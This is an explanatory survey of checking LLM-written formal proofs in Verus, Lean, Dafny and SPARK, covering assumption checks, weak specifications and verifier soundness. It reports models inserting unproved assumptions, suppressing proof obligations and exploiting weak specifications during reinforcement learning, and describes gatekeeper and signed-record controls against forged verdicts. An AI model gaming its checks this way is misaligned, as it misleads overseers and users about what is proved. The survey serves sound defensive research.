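The check for assumptions searches for constructs on a forbidden list, so it can miss one that isn't listed. A low rate of detected violations may therefore mean that the model has stopped cheating or that it has found a method the check doesn't recognise. Even a valid proof can earn an undeserved reward if the specification is weak, as happened in Tan's first run.

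Training makes such gaps more serious. If one attempt in a thousand exploits a gap, a user who samples the model a few times will probably never see it. In reinforcement learning, that attempt scores higher than the failed attempts in its group, so the model becomes more likely to exploit the gap again. Supervised training can also teach the model to cheat if the attempt gets into the collection of accepted proofs. The model could learn to exploit a bug in the verifier in the same way.

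## Unproved assumptions in accepted proofs: the checks used in Verus and Lean

Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026), in *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, had Claude write a Verus proof for a list data structure in Rust. Verus reported "45 verified, 0 errors", but the proof contained 11 "assume" statements, which Verus accepts without proof. Verus would have reported the same result even if some of those assumptions had been false.

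### Why verifiers accept statements without proof

Practical verifiers need to let programmers assume statements without proof. A program depends on hardware, libraries and an operating system that usually lie outside the verified code, so its proof has to assume how they behave. Programmers also use assumptions to mark unfinished parts of a proof.

The table lists the constructs in Verus that Strelbytska and colleagues check for, Dafny's equivalents, and those in Lean that Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, check for:

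| Language | Construct | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Verus | assume | The stated fact |
| Verus | admit | Whatever the proof still has to show at that point |
| Verus | external_body | That the function's body meets its postconditions |
| Verus | axiom | The lemma's statement |
| Dafny | assume | The stated fact |
| Dafny | Lemma without a body | The lemma's postconditions |
| Lean | sorry | The statement whose proof it replaces |
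| Lean | axiom | The declared statement |
| Lean | native_decide | The result of a computation that compiled code carries out |

An assumption made in good faith can undermine a proof as much as one meant to deceive. Yang and colleagues describe an example from Atmosphere, a false lemma that removing the first entry of a sequence leaves no other entry with the same value. Applied to [1, 1], the lemma implies that [1] doesn't contain 1, but Verus can also prove that it does. A proof that used the lemma on this sequence would therefore contain a contradiction, from which Verus could prove anything, including that 49 is even.

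### Comparing the model's file with the task

A model can make a proof easier by changing the task or by assuming what it should prove. Each needs its own check.

The task-integrity check for Verus is lynette, a tool from the AutoVerus project. It parses the original file and the model's file, leaves out the proof annotations, and requires the rest to be identical, including the executable code, the function signatures, the preconditions and postconditions, and the definitions that the specification uses. The model may add its own lemmas and definitions but may not delete anything.

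lynette deliberately ignores what happens inside a proof, so that the model can prove a lemma in any way it likes. It therefore also accepts a proof that consists of an assumption. Strelbytska and colleagues extended it with a second check, which looks for the constructs in the table and rejects any that the original file didn't contain. The two checks catch different changes:

| Change in the model's file | Task comparison | Check for new assumptions |
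|---|---|---|
| Adds an assertion or a proved lemma | Accepts | Accepts |
| Narrows a precondition | Rejects | Accepts |
| Edits a line of executable code | Rejects | Accepts |
| Adds an assumption inside a proof | Accepts | Rejects |
| Keeps an assumption from the task | Accepts | Accepts |

The second check can't forbid all assumptions, because many tasks include them. In VeruSAGE-Bench, Verus assumes the specification of every function except the one the model has to prove. Even the version without helper lemmas keeps a few axioms, because the proof would be impossible without them.

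The comparison is unnecessary if the model never returns the whole file. When Strelbytska and colleagues tested eleven models on their translated TLA+ tasks, each model returned only the body of one proof. A program inserted it into the original file, ran Verus and checked for new assumptions. This works when the whole proof belongs in one place. In other Verus programs, invariants and assertions appear between lines of executable code, so a comparison like lynette's is more practical.

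Such checkers can also reject correct proofs. Yang and colleagues report that this occasionally happened in their VeruSAGE system but don't give a rate.

### How often models broke the rules

Yang and colleagues measured what happens without a checker. In their prompt, they told the general coding agent not to change the code or the specification, add assumptions or axioms, or leave any lemma without a complete proof. They also told it to run the checker on its finished file and fix any violations.

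Without the checker, the agent broke the rules on 14% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 4, 7% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2% with GPT-5. With the checker, the rate fell below 1.5% for every model. Judging success only by whether Verus accepted the proof could therefore have overstated Sonnet 4's success rate by up to 14 percentage points.

The checker seems to have helped mainly by reporting violations, which the model could then remove before continuing with the proof. The written rules alone were apparently not enough, although Yang and colleagues don't say whether the prompt without the checker still contained all of them.

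The remaining violations tended to occur when a model couldn't find a proof, so the violation rates are hard to interpret as a measure of honesty. GPT-5 proved fewer tasks than Sonnet 4, which gave it more opportunities to cheat, but it also stopped trying much sooner. A model that stops early has less reason to add an assumption than one that keeps trying.

Rates from other experiments aren't directly comparable. For example, Ma and colleagues' models worked on different tasks under different rules, and their rates are calculated over submissions, though one attempt could contain several submissions.

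### Separate accounts for the model and the verdict

A model can make these checks useless if it can record their results itself. Coding agents often have administrator rights on the machine where they work, and could use them to mark an unfinished proof as accepted.

Strelbytska and colleagues prevent this with three separate user accounts. The prover is the model session that writes the proof, and the reviewer is a second session that reads it. The gatekeeper is a set of ordinary programs. A proof counts only once it reaches the main branch of a shared repository, and only the gatekeeper can put it there:

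1. The prover saves a version of the proof on a working branch and asks the gatekeeper for the mechanical checks and a review.
2. The gatekeeper runs the checks, obtains the review, and records the results.
3. The prover asks the gatekeeper to move this version to the main branch. The gatekeeper agrees only if the version has passed both the checks and the review, and has never received a rejection.

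The condition about earlier rejections matters because a language model's judgment can vary between readings. Without this condition, the prover could submit the same version repeatedly until the reviewer accepted it.

The gatekeeper signs each record with a cryptographic key that the prover can't read. Each record also includes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the previous one, so deleting a record breaks the chain, and the gatekeeper checks for this. The prover can read the records but can't write to them. It has no direct access to the repository's files and can run only eight fixed commands through the gatekeeper.

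A similar separation protected the reference proofs in the test of eleven models. The programs that queried the models ran under credentials without access to the files with the answers.

Necula and Lee's proof-carrying code did not need separate accounts, because the user ran the checker on the user's own machine. Anyone who receives a Verus file and reruns both the verifier and the checks does not need them either. Separate accounts matter most when an automated process relies on a stored verdict and nobody reruns the verifier and the checks.

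### Permitted axioms in Lean

Vero, a benchmark by Ye and colleagues, uses Lean. It contains 43 software projects with 2,705 specifications, which the researchers translated from Python, Dafny, Verus and Rocq. In one mode, the model receives the code and must prove that it meets every specification. In the other, the model also writes the code. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting did best, completing 25 projects in the first mode and 27 in the second.

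Vero's grader has three layers of defence. The first protects the task. Markers in each file show where the model may write, and the grader copies only the text between these markers into a fresh copy of the project, so the model's other changes have no effect.

The second layer examines what each proof rests on. Lean's command "#print axioms" lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those it uses only through other lemmas. Vero accepts three, which are the standard axioms of Lean's logic:

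- **Propositional extensionality:** two statements that imply each other are equal.
- **Quotient soundness:** elements that a chosen relation connects become equal when Lean groups them by that relation.
- **Choice:** it is possible to pick an element from any type that has one.

If a proof contains "sorry", its list of axioms includes sorryAx, and the grader counts the specification as unfinished. The grader rejects a proof that depends on any other axiom. The people who prepare a project can permit further axioms, but the published benchmark records each exception.

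This layer rejected 368 results, about 1.7% of the 21,640 total (four models or settings × two modes × 2,705). Most of the rejections were for using native_decide, a legitimate Lean command that settles a question by compiling and running a program, not for attempts to cheat. Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks proofs, doesn't check that computation, so the proof also relies on the compiler.

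One example concerns Base58, a way of writing numbers with 58 characters. The theorem states that converting any number from 0 to 57 into its character and back returns the same number, and checking all 58 cases confirms it. GPT-5.5 checked them with native_decide, and the grader rejected the proof because native_decide relies on trusting the compiler. In this project, 25 of GPT-5.5's specifications passed and the other 28 failed for this reason. If the grader had trusted the compiler, GPT-5.5 would probably have completed a 28th project.

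Ye and colleagues report that, of the specifications GPT-5.5 left unproved in Vero, the grader rejected 14% as cheating. GPT-5.5 left 343 specifications unproved when it also had to write the code. If the 14% refers to this mode, it amounts to about 48 specifications, or 2% of all 2,705. The rejections for cheating seem to include those for using `native_decide`. If so, the Base58 project alone accounts for more than half of all the rejections for cheating.

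In the same mode, Claude Opus 4.8 had only 21 specifications rejected for their axioms, but it didn't attempt another 1,074. Its low count, like GPT-5's on VeruSAGE-Bench, is partly due to the missing attempts.

The third layer checks for declarations by the model that add no axiom but can change what a specification means, or make the proof apply to a different definition from the code that runs. A program flags certain kinds of suspicious declarations, rejects the clearest cases, and passes the others to a language model, which judges them from the surrounding code.

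The researchers found such a case while developing the benchmark. One submission for a library of shortest-path algorithms gave the same output as the reference on all 20,440 graphs they generated, so ordinary tests would have accepted it, but its proofs weren't about the algorithm that ran. The Lean feature that made this possible has no legitimate use in a model's implementation, so the grader now rejects it there.

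### When no proof exists

Sometimes a model can't find a proof because the specification is wrong. If only a finished proof counts, the model can then succeed only by breaking the rules. Vero also lets the model submit a formal proof that the given code violates a specification, that no code can meet it, or that several specifications contradict each other.

GPT-5.5 found a contradiction between two specifications of a function that decodes characters of Base64, another text encoding. One required the function to recognise "=" as padding, which fills up the end of a text. The other required it to reject every character whose code lies between those of "9" (57) and "A" (65). The code of "=" is 61, so no function can meet both specifications. The researchers had missed this in their own review, and corrected it by excluding "=" from the second specification.

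During preparation of the 43 projects, this method uncovered 38 faulty specifications in nine of them, as well as six groups of specifications that contradicted each other. In one project, three specifications stated that combining two bit sequences preserves the length of the first. The code stops at the end of the shorter sequence, so combining 111 with 1 gives a single bit. The specifications needed the condition that both sequences have the same length.

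A formal refutation is much stronger evidence than a model's explanation of why a task is impossible. In Strelbytska and colleagues' system, the prover may also claim that a property is false, but a second model session judges the argument without a formal check. That session caught the false counterexample to the leader-election property. In Vero, Lean checks the refutation and a person then decides how to correct the specification. The correction can also be wrong. For another group of specifications in the same project, the model that the researchers used as an auditor rejected their first repair.

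### Forbidden constructs or a report of all assumptions

A common objection to these checks is that a list of forbidden constructs is never complete. It covers only the constructs its developers thought of, and a new version of the language can add others.

Lean's axiom report largely resolves the objection for assumptions. The grader doesn't need a list of everything forbidden, because it rejects any proof that uses an axiom other than the three permitted ones. Lean generates the report from the finished proof rather than the file's text, so the way a model writes an assumption makes no difference. A theorem's report also includes the assumptions in every lemma the theorem depends on, even indirectly.

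The same approach makes sense for Verus and Dafny. A verifier skips a proof obligation whenever it processes one of these constructs, so it is well placed to record each omission. A separate tool that searches the source has to recognise every form the construct can take. Comparing the assumptions with those in the task, as Strelbytska and colleagues do, would still be useful because it separates the assumptions the model added from those people had already accepted.

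But some violations don't appear even in a complete list of axioms, which is why Vero needs its third layer. That layer again depends on known patterns and a language model's judgment, so the objection still applies to declarations that change the meaning of a specification. Limiting the kinds of declarations a model may add would narrow this gap, but it would also reject some legitimate proofs.

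The reader of a report also has to decide whether to accept the assumptions it lists. The Base58 proofs depend on Lean's compiler, which may be acceptable for a text encoding but not for a safety-critical system. For Verus and Dafny, the report would also not list the verifier and the solver, which the reader has to trust in any case.

### Fewer assumptions for linked lists

Antoneac and colleagues aim to reduce the number of assumptions. They study doubly linked lists, in which each entry records the next and previous entries. These lists are hard to verify because one change affects several entries, and the links in both directions have to stay consistent.

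In the version they examined most closely, the entries occupy numbered slots in an array. If the first entry is in slot 4, the next in slot 1 and the last in slot 3, the proof describes this as the sequence [4, 1, 3]. It has to show that the stored links always match the sequence.

The researchers first wrote annotations by hand and ended up with nine "assume" statements and three unproved lemmas. A second attempt had six and two, but it covered fewer operations and left out insertion in the middle of the list and deletion. They then gave Claude the larger goal of proving twelve conditions for all eight operations of the list. Its proof started with 75 "assume" statements, which fell to 11 in three steps:

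- New conditions and lemmas, which rule out cycles in the list, removed 17.
- Ghost variables, which preserve facts that the solver would otherwise lose after the next operation, removed 44, together with stronger postconditions for one function.
- Direct witnesses removed three.

The last 11 all concern the same missing step, which is to show that following the links k times from the first entry leads to position k in the sequence. In the example, two steps from slot 4 lead to slot 3, which is at position 2, counting from 0. This is easy to see for any particular list, but Claude didn't manage to prove it in general.

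The researchers turned their experience into a "skill", a folder of instructions and examples that a coding agent reads before it starts. It tells the agent to report a bug rather than weaken the specification to fit the code. They tried it on three kinds of list:

| List | Model | "Assume" statements | Axioms | Lines | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Array slots | Codex 5.2 | 46 | 0 | 612 | 10 |
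| Array slots | Claude 4.6 | 18 | 1 | 1,122 | 20 |
| Array slots | Claude 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 1,539 | 40 |
| Array slots, prompt asking for a full proof | Claude 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 2,259 | 50 |
| Rust's standard library | Claude 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 485 | 10 |
| SlotMap library | Claude 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 762 | 10 |

Two runs therefore closed the gap in the earlier proof. It is unclear how much the skill helped, because both runs used Claude 4.8 at its highest setting, and Antoneac and colleagues report no run of the same model without the skill.

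The last two rows show why counting only "assume" statements is misleading. Verus has limited support for the library code behind these lists. For such code, the skill instructs the agent to mark functions as external_body and describe their behaviour in specifications, which Verus accepts without examining the code. These proofs contain no "assume" statements, but each rests on eight axioms.

Even a complete count of assumptions doesn't measure the risk, since one false assumption can do more damage than 46 true ones. The count also depends on how much the specification requires, so Antoneac and colleagues rate how precisely each specification describes the order of the entries. The Codex run had the most assumptions and still received the lowest rating, which they give to specifications that cover only which entries the list contains and which come first and last.

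## Security software in SPARK: correct proofs of incomplete specifications

A proof without any unproved assumptions can still establish very little, because the verifier proves only what the specification requires. This Dafny method is supposed to sort a list of integers:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
{
  r := [];
}
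```

The postcondition requires only that r is in order. An empty list has no two entries that could be out of order, so the postcondition holds, even though the method throws its input away. Stricter specifications allow fewer results. For the input [3, 1, 3]:

| What the specification requires of r | Results it allows |
|---|---|
| In order | [], [5], [0, 0, 0] and infinitely many others |
| In order, same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] and infinitely many others |
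| In order, same length, only values from the input | [1, 1, 1], [1, 1, 3], [1, 3, 3], [3, 3, 3] |
| In order, same elements with the same counts | [1, 3, 3] |

In Dafny, the requirement in the last row takes one more line:

```
  ensures multiset(r) == multiset(a)
```

A multiset records how often each value occurs, here 1 once and 3 twice. Dafny now rejects the empty list, because its counts differ from those of any input with entries. Only one ordered list has the right counts, since the values must appear from smallest to largest, each as often as in the input. This closes the loophole for integers. For records sorted by one field, the specification would still allow records with the same value in that field to appear in either order, so somebody has to decide whether their order matters.

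### What the agents built

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a similar gap in security software. Coding agents wrote almost 76,000 lines of SPARK, which GNATprove verified. The software includes cryptographic algorithms, the network protocols SSH, TLS and IKEv2, a certificate authority, and a chat client that runs without a general-purpose operating system. The agents ran first on GPT-5.5 and later on Claude Opus 4.8.

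An agent started from a published standard or a description in ordinary language. It wrote the tests, specification, code and proof annotations, and made repairs using error messages from GNATprove and the tests. A human supervisor set the direction, chose among the agent's proposals and reviewed the specifications, but wrote no code, specifications or proofs for these modules. The supervisor also had to watch for cheating, because in one early version the agent suppressed failing proof obligations with SPARK's equivalent of "assume".

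For FrodoKEM, one of the cryptographic schemes, this took about six hours of supervision. A junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable implementation and proof. Philipp estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving, but calls this single comparison only illustrative.

GNATprove proved all 49,280 obligations, but they cover very different things:

| Software | What GNATprove proved | Obligations |
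|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library | Correct results for the hash functions, AES and X25519; mainly the absence of run-time errors for the other algorithms | 34,820 |
| Certificate authority | Correct parsing; no run-time errors elsewhere | 2,696 |
| TLS and chat client | No run-time errors | 3,496 |
| IKEv2 | No run-time errors | 2,039 |
| SSH | No run-time errors | 1,190 |
| Hash map | Correct results | 5,039 |

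Ruling out run-time errors, such as overflows and out-of-bounds array accesses, matters for security software because attackers often exploit them. But a protocol without run-time errors can still send the wrong message, and no proof in the collection shows that a protocol follows its standard or is secure. The number of obligations is a poor measure of how much of the intended behaviour the proofs cover, since every array access adds to it. A tenth of the obligations also belong to the hash map, whose code and specification a person wrote.

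Weaker checks cover some of what the proofs leave out. They include official test vectors (inputs with expected outputs) and connections to independent programs such as OpenSSH. Philipp reports 1,600 tests without breaking the number down, and did not separately audit the tests the agents wrote. An agent that misreads a standard can make the same mistake in both the code and its tests.

### Two defects that passed the proof

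FrodoKEM lets two parties agree on a secret key, and has several parameter sets for different levels of security. One routine encodes a message as a table of numbers, and the agent's version always put two bits into each number. This is correct for the smallest parameter set, but the larger ones need three or four bits. GNATprove had shown that the routine stays within its arrays and never overflows, which is true however many bits go into each number. The test vectors for the smallest set also passed, and only those for the larger sets revealed the defect.

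Philipp presents this as a correct proof of a wrong specification, but "missing" seems more accurate than "wrong", because GNATprove had proved only the absence of run-time errors for FrodoKEM. A full specification would have caught the defect if its author had read the standard correctly. However, the same agent would have written that specification and might have specified two bits there too.

The other defect was in SSH. After the handshake, both sides derive their encryption keys by hashing four values in a fixed order:

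- **Standard:** HASH(K, H, X, session_id)
- **Agent's code:** HASH(K, X, H, session_id)

K is the shared secret, H is a hash of the handshake, and X is a letter that distinguishes keys for different purposes. The agent had swapped H and X. GNATprove still proved every obligation because none concerned their order. The handshake with OpenSSH also appeared to work, since it depends on H but not on the derived keys. The first encrypted packet failed because the two sides had computed different keys.

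Two copies of the agent's program would have computed the same wrong keys and communicated with each other without errors. For the same reason, one of the library's stronger results is a limited check against the standard. For the signature scheme LMS, GNATprove proved that a signature made with a fresh key passes the library's own verification, but this doesn't show that other programs would accept the signature.

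Ordinary postconditions cannot express some security properties. For example, a password check that compares byte by byte and stops at the first difference returns the right answer, but its running time reveals how many leading bytes of the guess were correct. The agents' code had to pass tests by TIMECOP and dudect, which can detect such leaks but do not prove their absence.

Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish formal specifications along with their prose. The swapped fields would then have caused a proof obligation to fail, and the agent would not have chosen what it had to prove.

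### Full reward for a trivial program

The weak specifications in the SPARK project led to two known defects. In training, a model can learn to exploit weak specifications systematically, as happened in Max Tan's first run in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote Dafny code for programming problems with given specifications, and its average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581, out of a maximum of 1.

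The logged answers showed two shortcuts. One problem, Cowbell Packing, required only that the result not be negative, so the model returned 0. Another asked for the remaining area of a farm of size a by b. Its postcondition required the result to equal RemainingFarmArea(a, b), a helper function in the same file that computes a*b - a - b + 1, so the model simply called the helper.

Both answers are rightly marked "verified", but they do different kinds of harm. The Cowbell program is useless. The farm program is correct as long as the formula is correct. For a = 5 and b = 4, it returns 12 whether or not the model worked out the formula itself. A leaked solution therefore spoils the training signal but does not endanger a user.

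Tan examined only five problems at each checkpoint, so how much of the reward came from shortcuts is unknown. He then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the specifications of a larger collection of tasks and removed those that were unfaithful, too revealing or too easy. This left 1,149 of 2,334 tasks, including only 196 of the 677 from the source he had used in the first run and 294 of the 443 from DafnyBench. The best held-out reward fell to 0.247 on the filtered tasks, though part of this drop may reflect harder problems.

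### Verified programs on ordinary tests

Breen and colleagues took more care with their 250 contest problems. Another model compared each specification with the original problem and flagged 14 that needed changes. In one of them, the answer was a selection of objects, but the specification let a program choose the same object twice. They also tried to verify placeholder code for the problems and, for 234 of them, programs that return a constant or an empty result, but none of this code passed.

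This test would have caught both the Cowbell program and the sorting method that returns an empty list. It would miss weaker loopholes, such as one that lets a program turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 1, 1], because that program's result depends on the input and so isn't a constant.

Fewer than half of the verified solutions to the easy problems passed the contests' own tests. On the medium problems only 6 of 52 passed, while 44 ran out of time and 2 ran out of memory. One reason for the timeouts, besides the missing limits in the specifications, is that Dafny translates sets and maps into slow Python, so some of these programs may use an adequate algorithm. It is encouraging that none of the 52 gave a wrong answer, but those that timed out might have done so on tests they did not finish.

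### Three ways to fail

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, distinguish three kinds of failure. Their example is a method that should return the largest number in a list, with a predicate MaxCorrect in a separate specification file:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| The verifier rejects the program | A loop invariant is missing |
| The verifier accepts it, but no postcondition refers to the specification | MaxCorrect is right, but the method has no postcondition |
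| A postcondition refers to the specification, but the specification is too weak | MaxCorrect accepts any result that isn't negative, so the method may return 0 for [5, 3, 7] |

They detect the failure in the middle row by searching the program's text for at least one postcondition that mentions a predicate or function from the specification file. This is a crude test of meaning. The complete specification of Sort above would fail because its postconditions are written directly into the method, and the weak version would pass if someone moved it into a predicate called Sorted.

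Vempaty and colleagues applied the search to programs that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote with an earlier pipeline, which uses Dafny as an intermediate step towards Python. On the HumanEval problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs. Only 5.3% of the accepted programs had any postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that mentioned the specification. This is largely because the example in the pipeline's prompt has no postcondition. Since 92.6% of the programs passed HumanEval's basic tests, most of the code was apparently correct, but the proofs provided little evidence of this.

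The researchers' pipeline enforces the rule about postconditions. Among the verified Rust programs it generated, 124 of 1,080 (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) on another. These rates are only a rough measure of weak specifications, because some failures may come from time limits or faulty translation instead.

They may also miss many weak specifications, because a correct program can have a weak specification. On the second benchmark, the researchers ran four more checks on the 1,316 programs that had passed the hidden tests. One turns the postcondition into a program and tests whether it accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones. Another compares the precondition with a reference. Only 535 programs, or 41%, passed all four.

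### Comparing code, documentation and annotations

One remedy is to describe the task several times and look for disagreements. Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Clover*, do this with code, a description in ordinary language, and formal annotations. Dafny first checks that the code meets the annotations. GPT-4 then reconstructs one text from another, and Clover compares the result with the original:

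| GPT-4 starts from | It reconstructs | How Clover compares the two versions |
|---|---|---|
| Annotations | Code | Runs both on sample inputs |
| Description | Code | Runs both on sample inputs |
| Description | Annotations | Asks Dafny to prove them equivalent |
| Annotations | Description | Asks GPT-4 |
| Code | Description | Asks GPT-4 |

Suppose the code sorts correctly but its annotations require only an ordered result. GPT-4 might infer from these annotations that the code should sort, and write a normal sorting routine, so comparing that routine with the original code wouldn't reveal the missing requirement. But given the description "sorts a list", GPT-4 would probably write annotations that also require each element to appear as many times in the output as in the input. Dafny couldn't prove these equivalent to the original annotations, so Clover would reject the program.

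On textbook-level Dafny programs, Clover accepted up to 87% of the correct examples and none of the deliberately incorrect ones. It also found six incorrect programs in another, human-written collection. A person would still need to review the correct programs it rejected, and the results may not hold for larger software.

Clover also requires a description precise enough to determine the result for every input, and real requests often aren't that precise. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example "remove duplicates". For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. If the user wants [1, 3, 4] but GPT-4 consistently uses the other meaning, the code, description and annotations can all agree even though the program returns [1, 2, 3, 4].

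### Testing the specification instead of the code

Concrete examples can settle such ambiguities. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) use such examples to test specifications. They gave models 110 Dafny programs with comments and tests but without specifications or proofs. One test sorts the array [7, 3, 4, 6] and asserts that the result is [3, 4, 6, 7].

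Dafny tries to prove this test's assertion from the method's specification, without looking at the method's body, whereas running the test would check only the code. If the specification requires only an ordered array, the result could also be [0, 0, 0, 0], so the proof fails even though the code is right. Once the specification also requires the same elements as the input, with the same counts, the assertion follows.

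Together, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 produced annotations that Dafny accepted for 108 of the 110 programs (98.2%) within eight attempts. The researchers compared the specifications by hand with expert-written ones and found 106 of 110 logically equivalent. When Opus worked alone, 7 of the 165 failed attempts they examined had code that verified but a weak specification that the tests exposed.

Ordinary tests cannot detect a specification that requires too much. One program searches [3, 2, 1, 3] for 3, and its comment allows it to return either position 0 or position 3. The model's specification required the first occurrence, which the code happened to return. To catch such specifications, Faria and colleagues add assertions that should fail, such as "the result is 0". If Dafny can prove one, the specification is too strict. With this feedback, Opus corrected all four specifications that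 differed from the experts' versions.

These results depend on good tests and correct code, and the researchers had refined many of the tests themselves. The FrodoKEM encoder passed every test vector for one parameter set, and a specification could similarly pass a limited set of examples.

Writing a correct specification is much harder when the code is faulty, because a model can mistake the fault for intended behavior. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examines specifications that models wrote for incorrect C programs. Human reviewers judged 15 of 50 specifications from GPT-5.5 to be correct, and 14 of 50 from the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

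### What human review catches

People miss weak specifications too. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a method that finds the common elements of two arrays. It required every element of the result to occur in both arrays and the result to contain no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty list satisfies it, as an empty list also satisfied the sorting specification. An automated test with altered outputs, like the one SAFE used to select its training data, revealed the gap. The corrected specification also requires the result to include every element that occurs in both arrays.

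Review and proof find different errors. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports a human review of 300 programming problems with formal specifications, 14 of which turned out to be wrong:

| How the error came to light | Specifications |
|---|---|
| Human review alone | 9 |
| Human review and a proof attempt | 3 |
| A proof attempt alone, after the specification had passed review | 2 |

For the nine errors that only reviewers found, a proof had already shown that an executable version of the postcondition agreed with the formal one, but both versions contained the same mistake.

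The reviewer's task is easier when people state the requirements formally from the start. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) tested three older models on annotating C functions. The models weakened the intended behaviour in 114 of 909 outputs when it was given only in ordinary language, but in only 2 of 1,818 when they received formal preconditions and postconditions.

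At least two researchers independently classified each of these outputs. They disagreed more than 275 times for the descriptions in ordinary language, which Fan and colleagues attribute to the language's ambiguity. So careful readers can disagree about whether a formal specification matches an English sentence.

### Why the intention stays unproved

A proof relates one formal text to another, so somebody has to write an intention down in logic before anyone can prove something about it. That produces another specification, which may be wrong. Lahiri likewise says that only the user can ultimately decide whether a specification is right.

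The remedies narrow the gap between the specification and the intention in different ways. Clover compares several descriptions of the intention, but one misunderstanding can affect them all. Tests define the correct behavior only for particular inputs. A reviewer compares the specification with the intention directly but can make mistakes and may not have considered every case.

Reviewing a specification can still take much less work than reviewing the whole program and its proof. Someone checking a sorting routine has to understand two postconditions, which are the same for every sorting algorithm. They don't have to follow the loops, invariants and lemmas, because the verifier checks those. If a model later replaces the algorithm with a faster one, the old review remains valid as long as the specification hasn't changed.

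In a larger program, the reader can concentrate on the functions that outside code calls and the definitions used in their specifications. A mistake in an internal function's specification may make the proof fail, but if the proof succeeds, the outer specification still holds.

The saving is smaller when specifications are long, as in VeruSAGE-Bench, where they take up about half of an average task. It also depends on how they are written. For a method that counts the distinct values in a sorted array, an expert in Faria and colleagues' comparison wrote that the result equals the size of the set of values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a recursive function that goes through the array and compares neighbours. The two are equivalent, but a reader of the recursive version has to work out why comparing neighbours is enough, which is almost the same work as checking the code. There is no saving for the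 farm problem, because its specification is the formula itself.

A user who can't read formal specifications can still judge examples. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, generates several candidate programs and shows the user inputs on which they differ. For "find the shared elements from two lists", it asks whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. Answering "no" rules out every program that keeps duplicates. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgments about generated code rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder, and the developers needed only a few yes-or-no answers to settle the points on which the programs differed. The study was small and used benchmark problems, and an approved example isn't a complete specification.

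## Boogie and its solver: checking the verifier itself

Even if a Dafny program has a complete specification and a proof without unproved assumptions, Dafny can be wrong to accept it. The verdict depends on the software that produces it, and the user also relies on the compiler that makes the accepted program executable:

| Component | What it does | A fault that would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny's translator | Turns the program and its specification into a Boogie program | It omits the check that an array index is in range |
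| Background axioms | Describe Dafny's sets, sequences and memory to the solver | Two axioms contradict each other, so every statement becomes provable |
| Boogie | Removes loops and assignments and generates the verification condition | It overlooks a variable that a loop changes |
| Z3 | Tries to prove the verification condition | It reports a contradiction where there is none |
| Dafny's compiler | Turns the accepted program into Python or another language | The compiled program behaves differently from the verified one |

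A soundness bug is a fault that makes a tool accept something false. Most other faults only make the tool crash or reject something true, which wastes time but doesn't produce a wrong "verified" result.

### What testing has found

Researchers look for such faults mainly by fuzzing, or running a tool on many randomly generated inputs. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, Donaldson (2026) recounts that random C programs exposed fifty bugs in Frama-C, all since fixed. He and others have also fuzzed Dafny's verifier and compiler. He considers compiler bugs particularly insidious because neither code review nor verification would reveal them.

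Few published counts separate soundness bugs from other bugs. *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers* (2018) reports soundness or precision issues in four of six mature tools, and *Crash-free Deductive Verifiers* (2026) looks for crashes in the verifier VerCors.

*Model-Based Testing of an Intermediate Verifier Using Executable Operational Semantics* (2025) reports the most direct test of Boogie, which compared its verdicts on generated programs with the results of executing them. In that test, Boogie never accepted a program that failed. But random programs rarely contain the unusual formulas that expose solver bugs, so the test mostly checks Boogie's own code, not the solver.

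Solvers have a worse record. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, cites dozens of known soundness bugs in Z3 and adds new ones. One concerns a set B of integers with three conditions:

- B contains only numbers from {0, 1, 2, 3}
- B contains 0
- the union of B with itself has four elements

The set B = {0, 1, 2, 3} meets all three conditions, but Z3 reported that no such set exists. In total, Philipp found soundness defects in five solvers and in three programs that check solvers' proofs. One of those checkers accepted a "proof" that a formula is contradictory even though it contained no reasoning.

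None of the solver defects affects the formulas that Verus generates for the programs in Philipp's study, but the version of Verus he used has three known soundness bugs of its own. Each bug lets Verus accept a proof of a false statement in a file with no "assume" or similar construct. In one of them, a procedure for evaluating expressions treats two different bit shifts as equal.

### Certifying a single run of Boogie

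Proving once and for all that Boogie is correct would be very hard because it has more than 30,000 lines of C# and its developers keep changing it. In *Formally Validating a Practical Verification Condition Generator*, Parthasarathy, Müller and Summers (2021) check individual runs instead. Each time their version of Boogie verifies a procedure, it also writes a proof that if the verification condition is true, the procedure is correct. Isabelle, a proof assistant with a small core like Lean's, checks this proof. Boogie can therefore contain bugs, as long as none of them affected that run.

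The certificate covers Boogie's three main steps. For each step, it proves that if the result is correct, so was the program before the step.

**Removing loops.** To check one arbitrary pass in place of the whole loop, Boogie gives every variable that the loop changes an arbitrary value and then assumes the invariant. If Boogie missed s in the loop that adds up the integers from 1 to n, s would keep its initial value of 0 in the simplified program. The verifier would then accept the assertion that s = 0 after the loop, even though s is 6 when n = 3. The certificate rules this out by proving that each pass changes only variables that Boogie has given arbitrary values.

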